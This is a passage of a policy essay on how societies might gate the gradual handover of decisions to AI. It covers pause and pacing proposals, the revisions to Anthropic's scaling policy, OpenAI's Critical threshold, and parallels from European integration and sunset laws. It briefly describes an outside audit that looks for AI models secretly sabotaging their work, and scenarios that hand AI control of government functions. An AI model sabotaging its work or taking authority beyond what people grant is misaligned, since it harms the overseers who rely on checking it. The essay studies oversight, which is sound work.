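| Altman: people should have agency over the future | Altman | An open transfer of power, but perhaps not a gradual one |
| Wang: no "handover" of society to AI | Wang | The same |
| Amodei: AI should not govern | Amodei | Giving AI a public office, but not clearly an accumulation of tasks |
| Anthropic: Claude building successive frontier models alone is not expected to be safe | Anthropic | Nothing, since it is an expectation and promises no limit |
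| Anthropic's constitution: avoid irrevocable high-stakes power for now | Anthropic | A grant that nobody can withdraw, which may become clear only when somebody tries |

A commitment would need a limit that outsiders could check and someone other than the speaker could enforce. A statute that let only human officials refuse disability benefits would qualify, although it would protect only their formal authority. Amodei has also called for legislation and for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. These proposals address who should watch and decide, but don't yet set a limit.

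Anthropic has gone beyond statements and changed its product by training Claude not to undermine oversight. This addresses trust handoff, since an AI that accepts correction is less dangerous to depend on. It does much less about decision handoff, because people could stop correcting Claude even if it accepted every correction they made.

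## Proposals for explicit collective decisions at set stages

A stage gate is a point fixed in advance at which delegation stops until a named body decides whether it may continue. It would create the moment of decision that critics say step-by-step delegation lacks. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers, company employees, lawmakers and an investor proposed ways to make people think or decide before AI goes further, but few of these proposals include everything a working gate needs.

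### What a gate has to specify

Whoever designs a gate has to settle what triggers it, who decides, what question they answer, and what happens if they don't reach a decision.

The trigger for a decision can be a date, a measurement or an event. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which designs safeguards for a single project to build human-level AI, would have staff report at regular intervals, when computing power passes set thresholds, and when they detect worrying capabilities. Dates are hard to manipulate but don't adjust to how fast AI is changing. Measurements keep pace with AI, but somebody has to take them honestly. The paper also lets technical staff, as well as leaders, start an emergency pause, which helps if leaders are avoiding evidence of a problem.

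At the benefits agency, the managers who bought the AI would be poor judges of whether it should get more authority. The wording of the question also matters. Managers asked whether the last grant of authority went well will look at error rates, but they have to consider all the authority the agency has handed over since the first year if they are asked whether claimants should live under the whole arrangement.

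The rule for what happens when a review reaches no decision can determine the outcome. Suppose a law lets the agency's AI decide claims for five years, with officials checking only samples. A board of nine then reviews the arrangement, and needs six votes either to renew the AI's authority or to end it. Five members vote to renew it and four vote to end it, so the board decides nothing. With those same votes, caseworkers go back to deciding claims if the law says the authority then lapses, but the AI keeps deciding them if the law says it continues.

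The rule also changes how they bargain. If the authority lapses by default, the five supporters need one more vote, which they might win by agreeing to test officials with planted errors every month. They needn't offer anything if it continues by default, because they already have what they want.

The effect grows over several gates. The agency's ladder has four moves between its five rungs. Suppose the board has a 60% chance of approving each move, a 10% chance of refusing it and a 30% chance of deadlock. If deadlock lets a move go ahead, the AI has about a 66% chance of eventually writing the rules on disability. If deadlock blocks the move, the chance is about 13%.

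A review isn't strictly a gate if delegation continues by default. But letting the AI's authority lapse automatically is also risky. A minister who disliked the AI could end its authority by leaving seats on the board empty, and if most caseworkers had already left, claimants might wait months for a decision. The law could instead impose a freeze, under which the AI keeps its current authority but gets no more. Automatic lapse suits a recent grant of authority, when staff can still take the work back, but a freeze is safer for an older one.

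### Bans and red lines

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This is one of the firmest defaults of any proposal, because the ban would stay in place if people couldn't agree on whether the two conditions had been met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the statement, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

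However, the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether those conditions are met. It isn't clear, for example, whether there would be a broad consensus if 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and 30% thought it might kill everyone. Public support is easier to measure. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that the institute's polling found the public generally agreed with the statement. The institute put agreement at 64%, with 5% supporting the status quo. A later poll could show that opinion had changed, but someone would have to decide whose opinion counts, since one country's voters can't consent for another's.

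The trigger is also uncertain, because a company can always say that its next model isn't superintelligent. The institute's earlier letter, from March 2023, asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That threshold was easier to check, but ordinary products soon passed it. A gate set at a fixed level of capability needs a procedure for updating that level.

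The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. Its organisers' examples include a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. With a red line, unlike a gate, people decide in advance and don't plan to reconsider. If governments miss the deadline, development continues. The prospects for an agreement looked poor in September 2026, when President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

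### Calls to pace development

Employees of AI companies were more cautious in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories warned that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

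The signatories ask for a way to slow or stop, but they don't say when to use it, who should decide, or what would justify speeding up again. Leaving these questions open may be why so many people at rival companies could sign, and it is defensible if no one yet has the tools. But until someone answers them, the default is to continue.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company wouldn't have to stop and wait for a decision. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm, so they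 recommend preparations that would be worth making even if the danger never arrives.

*Coordinated Pausing*, from 2023, proposes a scheme that comes closer to a true gate. When a developer finds dangerous capabilities in a model, it pauses some of its research, and other developers are told so that they can pause related work. They resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme works best for dangers that appear in a single model's test results, so it would not catch a problem such as a benefits agency giving an ordinary model too much authority.

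In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Developers would cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. The letter gives no way to tell when this has happened, since there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability.

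Later that month, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to only the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The first step is to let outsiders examine the models. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, describes a four-month pilot in which six specialists from Apollo Research will look for signs that OpenAI's models secretly sabotage their work. They will see some source code, training data, test results and unfinished models. OpenAI can restrict access for security, technical or commercial reasons. It can also remove confidential details and some evidence from Apollo's two published reports, but it can't remove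 a conclusion just for being unfavourable. These terms are useful for investigating the models, but nobody has agreed what must happen if Apollo finds sabotage.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. Their bill would let the government suspend an AI model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. This would make the government the decider and give it real power, but only in an emergency, and a gradual handover may never look like one. The new grants of authority at the benefits agency would fall far below that threshold, both individually and in total.

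How well a legal power to halt AI works also depends on the people who advise on using it. The American body that assesses new AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the body's staff to report to it informally. Some people hoped closer ties would bring the body more money and influence, while critics feared political pressure on its findings.

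### Making companies and founders disclose more

If a gate depends on how much AI research is automated, somebody has to measure that automation. In 2026, Apollo Research called for the US government to obtain reports on how much of the AI development loop companies have automated. Its staff had already argued for more attention to what happens inside companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies building the most advanced systems will use them internally before anyone else can.

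Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the first transparency laws on frontier AI don't focus on such indicators, so outsiders depend on whatever companies choose to release.

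Reports alone would not force a decision. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to be a single recognisable event, so regulators might receive 20 quarterly reports, none of which obviously called for action. A law could set a threshold for a reported figure in advance, such as AI leading 40% of a company's research projects, and require any company that reaches it to stop and wait for a decision.

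In a post on 16 November 2026, days before Anthropic listed its shares, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the term "handoverism". Parekh reports that Gurley also asked founders and regulators to disclose where they stand on handing control to AI.

A declaration of belief has no trigger, decider, question or default, so it can't stop anything by itself. It could still improve a gate by showing who is suitable for the deciding body. Teslo had the impression that her lab employee thought somebody else had already settled humanity's future. She also estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs accepts some version of a handover. If this newcomer's guess is even roughly right, a board of safety experts could easily include several people who want the endpoint they are supposed to judge. Claimants would want to know this, just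 as they would want to know if a board member owned shares in the vendor.

Founders could give an agreeable answer and change nothing. The disclosure would be more informative if they had to name a grant of authority they would refuse, because outsiders could later check whether they refused it.

### The agreed pause in *AI 2040*

The most complete proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a story published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, unlike the earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

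Both countries first declare their computing power and stop training new models. After long negotiations, they let training resume in data centres that each side can inspect. Companies must publish their research methods, though not the models themselves. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make AI trustworthy.

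If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The plan therefore specifies what triggers the decision, who makes it, what they must decide, and that the pause continues by default. It also provides for the collapse of the deal. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize them. If the deal ends, each country would rather destroy its computers than let the other side seize them, and a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

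The last gate, around 2040, is the weakest. Once people are very certain that AI systems are fully aligned, they give the systems the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This would cross the red line on nuclear weapons that the Global Call's organisers proposed a year earlier. It also differs from every earlier gate in the plan because people could hardly take back control of the missiles if they changed their minds.

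The public's part in that decision is unclear. The two governments decide, and the other countries observe without a full vote. In Alexander's account, AI forecasters and advisers help voters and politicians throughout the 2030s, and AI systems also do most of the research on whether AI is safe. People would therefore rely largely on evidence from AI when deciding whether to trust it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people working with AI on this problem would probably converge on wrong answers. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he nevertheless said that attempting the plan might produce warning signs that persuade leaders to stop altogether.

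Mowshowitz would prefer a slower handoff than the one in the story, and says its authors would too. Kokotajlo's group gives something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The plan is useful here mainly as an example of how much is needed to enforce a gate, including inspectors, chip records and a penalty for withdrawing.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Question | If nobody decides |
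|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | An attempt to build superintelligence | Missing | Is it safe, and does the public want it? | The ban stays |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A deadline for an agreement | Governments | What must AI never do? | Development continues |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Development continues |
| Amodei's three steps | Missing | Companies, then governments | How fast should AI advance? | Development continues |
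| *AI 2040* | AI reaches an agreed ceiling | The US and China | Is it safe to go further? | The pause stays |
| Apollo's reports | Could supply a measurement | Missing | Missing | Development continues |
| Gurley's disclosure | Missing | Missing | Missing | Development continues |

Most of these proposals concern the few frontier AI companies. An agency, hospital or bank that gradually delegates its decisions would need something more general.

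### Reviewing the total

In a cumulative review, an organisation compares all its grants of authority, taken together, against a fixed starting point. The benefits agency would keep a description of who decided what in its first year, and every few years its board would compare that description with who decides what now.

In the earlier example, the share of claimants who could get a person to reconsider their case fell by 3% a year, within the limit of 5% a year. If the agency instead had to stop once the share fell below 80% of its original level, it would stop in the eighth year. The board might then approve the change, but would have to discuss it first.

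The board has to compare its current position with having fewer grants, as well as with the start. In the example of the twenty grants, an agency with nine grants is 1.8 units a year better off than an agency with none. A board that made only that comparison would approve all nine, although five grants would be worth 5 units. A cumulative review therefore helps with interactions between grants only if somebody prepares the smaller alternatives and estimates risks that the agency's record is too short to reveal.

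Holding decisions at set stages does little to keep delegation from becoming hard to reverse. The board may discover only in year ten, when going back no longer makes sense, that it should have stopped in year five. An expiry clause can bring the discussion forward, but if twenty grants of authority expire on different dates, the board would justify each renewal separately. If they all expired on the same day, the board would have to consider them together. The agency would also need enough trained caseworkers to make letting a grant lapse a realistic option, or the board will always renew.

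### Reserving decisions for people

A reserved list names decisions that only people may make. The benefits agency's list might include refusing a claim, changing the definition of disability and setting the number of samples. Such a list sets a stopping point that a series of small steps lacks, and it can slow further delegation because managers have to argue openly for removing an item. It also keeps some people in practice at making these decisions. However, the list can miss combinations of delegated tasks that nobody foresaw. For example, an AI might make no reserved decision and still write every document on which people base theirs.

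In debates about advanced AI, the decision people most often propose to reserve for humans is whether an AI may improve itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the rule that AI systems shouldn't improve themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, and observes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Without such criteria, approval could become a formality. The paper's first recommendation is a partial answer. It says developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating that work. Engineers would then not be allowed to approve a change they can't explain.

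### Asking the public

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Its members hear evidence, question witnesses, discuss what they have heard and vote on recommendations. Governments usually keep the final decision.

Some assemblies have discussed AI. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total, considered when AI should have to explain its decisions, even if this made it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for a broader discussion of AI in Europe.

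The English juries suggest that ordinary people can tell one use of AI from another when they have several days to think. But neither exercise covered how much authority AI should hold in total. A jury that considers stroke diagnosis and then kidney matching could approve each for good reasons without noticing that the hospital would have no doctors left who could do either. To address interactions between grants, or to draw a line, an assembly has to be asked about the whole arrangement. An assembly has one clear advantage over an agency's own board in guarding against slippery slopes, which is that its members leave afterwards and so don't gain staff, money or status from the next grant.

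A referendum asks everyone, which makes its result harder for a later government to ignore. But voters can only say yes or no to somebody else's wording. *Should we build ASI*, an informal web poll, illustrates the difficulty. Visitors imagine a global vote on building superintelligence when experts give a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of human extinction. Builders may go ahead only if a majority votes yes. The rule is clear, but in a real vote nobody would know those percentages, and whoever chose them would have great influence over the result. (Visitors to such a site also choose themselves, so their answers say little about the public.)

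| Design | Interaction between grants | One grant leading to the next | Difficulty of going back | Lack of a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative review | Helps, if the board considers smaller totals | Reveals it late | Little effect | Supplies a comparison |
| Expiry clauses | Help only if grants expire together | Make supporters argue again | Force a decision but don't make it cheaper | Little effect |
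| Reserved decisions | Help with foreseen combinations | Help while exceptions stay rare | Keep some people in practice | Supply a line |
| Citizens' assembly | Helps if asked about the total | Helps, since members gain nothing | Little effect | Can recommend a line |
| Referendum | Helps if it covers the total | Can bind later governments | Little effect | Can adopt a line |

No design in the table makes it much easier to take authority back. The agency would have to do that separately, by paying to keep caseworkers who still decide claims.

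### Objections to gates

One objection is that gates can make the next step easier. Once a board has approved sampled checks, the agency's managers can tell doubters that independent people reviewed and accepted the system. Volokh expects official decisions to change attitudes in this way. If a board has approved twenty grants out of twenty, it may have been careful and happened to receive only sound proposals, or it may have stopped reading them.

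Some of this legitimacy would be deserved, since critics who complain that nobody consented to the total delegation can't also complain that consent makes it more acceptable. The danger is approval that only looks like consent. A board can reduce this danger by publishing what would have made it refuse and by giving reasons too specific for later managers to use as grounds for further delegation, such as "we approve this because caseworkers still write the rules". An auditor could also test the board, as the agency tests its caseworkers, by submitting a proposal with a serious known flaw.

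Parekh worries about who would control the gates. He thinks the more likely handover, at least for the next ten years, is to a few companies and the governments they ask to regulate them, and he warns that rules written by a few large developers tend to keep the industry small. Fist and colleagues likewise want to avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power. These concerns are a good reason not to let developers choose who decides, and to include people who have no stake in the industry. They are a weaker argument against having gates at all, because without gates the same companies make the decisions alone.

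Voters may also lack the knowledge to judge. Few people can say whether a test for deception in AI works, and a campaign could use bad evidence to frighten or reassure them. The Superintelligence Statement suggests having scientists judge whether the technology is safe and the public judge whether it wants it. That is sensible for many questions. For example, engineers can estimate how often a dam will fail, and the people downstream can say whether they accept the risk.

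It works less well when experts disagree widely. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. If that disagreement lasts, the scientific condition may never be met, and the statement's ban would then become permanent without anyone having chosen that. The objection is much weaker for the benefits agency, because claimants don't need to understand neural networks to say whether they want a person to hear their appeal.

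The hardest objection to gates at the frontier is that rivals may not stop, so a developer that halts at its own gate might only give its place to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers that would all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each fears losing if it slows down alone. The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" makes much the same point about companies and countries.

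Developers can make their promises conditional, with each agreeing to stop for as long as inspectors confirm that the others have stopped. If a cheating developer gains a month's lead for every month of secret work, and inspectors would catch it within a month, an honest developer risks losing only about a month. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and verification equipment might add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. These estimates come from the plan's supporters. One commenter on *AI 2040* replied that researchers might discover a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would miss.

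Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American work, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, a leading country could set up the first gate alone without losing its lead, but it would be taking a large risk on an untested claim.

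Competition is a much smaller problem for most organisations that delegate to AI. A national disability agency, for example, can pause further delegation for three months to ask claimants what they want without losing them to a rival.

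## How review points, expiry dates and precommitments have held up in practice

Stage gates for AI are mostly still proposals, but AI companies have set limits on themselves since 2023. Governments have attached referendums, expiry dates and reviews to the powers they hand over for much longer. These devices seldom stopped a transfer of authority outright. Their effect depended largely on who could renew or rewrite them, what happened if nobody acted, and whether anyone could still do the work another way.

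### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective computing power. It would set the tests to trigger early, so that a model was unlikely to pass a threshold unnoticed. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

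This pause commitment came close to a real stage gate, with a measured trigger and a default of stopping. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the most obvious excuse for carrying on, saying that dangers in other companies' models wouldn't make the same dangers acceptable in its own. It expected to loosen the limits substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

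But Anthropic could also change the promise it had made. Its board had to approve any amendments, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It also widened the exception, which, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, now let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it stopped requiring that level's security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

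Some of the reasons Anthropic gave for these changes were good. For example, testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests. But the policy's changelog justifies each version locally, by comparing it with the one before, so readers have to put the versions side by side to see how far the policy has moved since 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards that the whole industry would need and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. If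 several companies are level and one of them is careless, neither promise applies.

Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

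Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers.

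Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change in policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

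Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, which then informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the pause commitment was never tested. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, having to stop while careless rivals went on, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise after 29 months because it expected the drawbacks of keeping it to become too great.

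The limit on AI that does AI research has moved most often.

| Policy in force | What counted as crossing the line |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, with a higher line for dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

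In 2025, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher would have crossed a line that required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. The same model would not cross it in 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also clarifies that the line isn't crossed if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. That is a fair aim, but under this definition people could hand over nearly all the research to AI without crossing the line, provided that progress stayed steady and the last few researchers were still needed.

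Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even where it hadn't promised to, and gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. But none of the versions covers the cumulative handover to AI. In 2023 the company limited the policy to large-scale damage that a model causes directly, and excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. The policy would not have covered the benefits agency even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

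### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent limit did face a test. The company's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

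In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites that finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The pauses described earlier followed. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

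OpenAI released the model but restricted its strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI had published an awkward finding about its own product and accepted some commercial damage because of it. The threshold may explain only part of this decision, since the Hugging Face attack would have put OpenAI under pressure to act anyway.

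The framework also covers only which safeguards would be sufficient once a model is Critical, and an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends them. Nobody outside the company has to agree that a system with these abilities should exist, and reaching the threshold is treated as a reason to add protections and carry on. The framework slowed Astra and changed the form in which customers received it.

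### European integration

European governments have handed authority to common institutions since the 1950s without agreeing where to stop. They declared in the Treaty of Rome (1957) that they were determined to lay the foundations of "an ever closer union among the peoples of Europe", but did not say what form that union should finally take. People who wanted a federal state and people who wanted a large market could therefore both support the next step. The political scientist Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), described how each step created pressure for others. For example, once countries shared a market in coal and steel, their separate policies on transport and taxes began to interfere with it.

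Every member state must ratify a change to the EU treaties, so a single refusal leaves them as they are. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it a year later, after Denmark had won exemptions from the single currency and other policies. Denmark still uses the krone. Irish voters rejected one treaty in 2001 and another in 2008, then approved each in a second vote after Ireland received assurances.

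In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which only Ireland submitted to a referendum. The treaty took effect in December 2009, about three years after the date planned for the constitution. The votes delayed the transfer of powers to the EU and changed its form, but did not prevent most of it.

Other authority moved to the European level without a vote in any parliament. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could rely on the treaty directly in national courts, and that European law prevailed over national law. The treaty didn't spell out either principle, yet the two principles did as much as most later treaties to determine who decides what in Europe.

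Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried to supply the missing limit in its Lisbon judgment of June 2009. It found the treaty compatible with the German constitution but blocked ratification until parliament gave itself a stronger say in later transfers of power to the EU. Parliament did so in less than three months. The court also listed areas where a democracy must keep substantial room to decide for itself, including criminal law, police and military force, taxes and spending, welfare, schooling and family law. It added that the German people would have to adopt a new constitution before Germany could join a European federal state.

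This judgment contains most of what the critics of graduated delegation want, including a reserved list, an outer limit, and a named body to decide whether to cross it. Its practical effects have been modest. In 2012 the court let Germany join the eurozone's rescue fund on condition that German liability couldn't exceed €190 billion without Germany's consent. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank hadn't properly justified a programme of bond purchases. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The court has mostly attached conditions to transfers. It may also have deterred governments from proposing some, though that effect is hard to measure.

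Britain's European Union Act 2011 set up a referendum lock, which required the government to hold a referendum before it could approve a treaty change that gave the EU new powers over Britain, or give up Britain's veto in certain areas. A minister judged whether a change qualified. No change did before Britain voted to leave the EU, so Britain never held a referendum under the Act. When other EU countries wanted tighter budget rules and Britain objected, 25 of them signed a separate treaty outside EU law.

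The lock covered only new transfers, and many people who disliked the EU objected to powers it already had, such as those over migration between member states. Between 2012 and 2014 the government reviewed the whole arrangement and published 32 reports on the EU's powers, but a House of Lords committee criticised it for drawing no overall conclusion. In 2016 a referendum held under a separate law let voters decide on EU membership as a whole, and 51.9% chose to leave. Parliament repealed the lock in 2018.

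Britain could leave the European Union after 47 years because it still had a parliament, courts and a civil service that could take the work back. Trade negotiation was harder to take back, because European institutions had done it for Britain since 1973. The government recruited a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. The benefits agency would have the same difficulty finding caseworkers, and other countries may not have any left to recruit.

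### Powers that expire

Legislators often add expiry dates to emergency powers because they have little time to examine the powers first. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates.

One of the two, section 215, allowed the government to demand business records. From 2006 the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended the section four times between 2009 and 2011, although the public and many members of Congress didn't know about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The section lapsed again in March 2020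 after President Trump and Congress failed to agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use it in cases already open.

The legal scholar Emily Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that sunset clauses had led Congress to reassess counterterrorism powers less than supporters of the clauses had hoped. The first decade of section 215 supports her argument. After that, the expiry date was useful because opponents had finally learned the facts and could win by blocking a renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

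Other countries' records are similarly mixed. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. In 2007, Canada's parliament voted 159 to 124 against extending powers to question witnesses and to arrest people preventively, which the police had barely tried to use. It brought both powers back in 2013, with a new expiry date.

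Renewal is easiest when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. Under America's National Emergencies Act (1976), an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has extended it annually. If each renewal had carried a 5% chance of failure, the emergency would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 46 renewals up to 2025. It is an extreme case because it is the longest-running emergency, but dozens of others remain in force. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, which Congress failed to do for about four decades.

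Expiry clauses can work better when someone is assigned to do the reviews. In the 1970s, many American states adopted "sunset" laws that would close public agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that 36 states had adopted such laws and that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas gave the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff, and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies.

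### Cumulative effects in environmental law

Environmental law most directly answers the complaint that nobody examines the total effect. American regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects. The regulations stated that serious harm can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Canada, Britain and the European Union adopted similar duties.

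A proper review starts from whatever is at risk, such as a river or a caribou herd. The reviewer describes its condition before the projects began, adds up everything that affects it, and compares the total with what it can withstand. If a river can absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year and 40 mills each add three, every mill can truthfully report that its share is small. Only a reviewer who adds the shares together will find that the total is 120 tonnes, which is more than the river can absorb.

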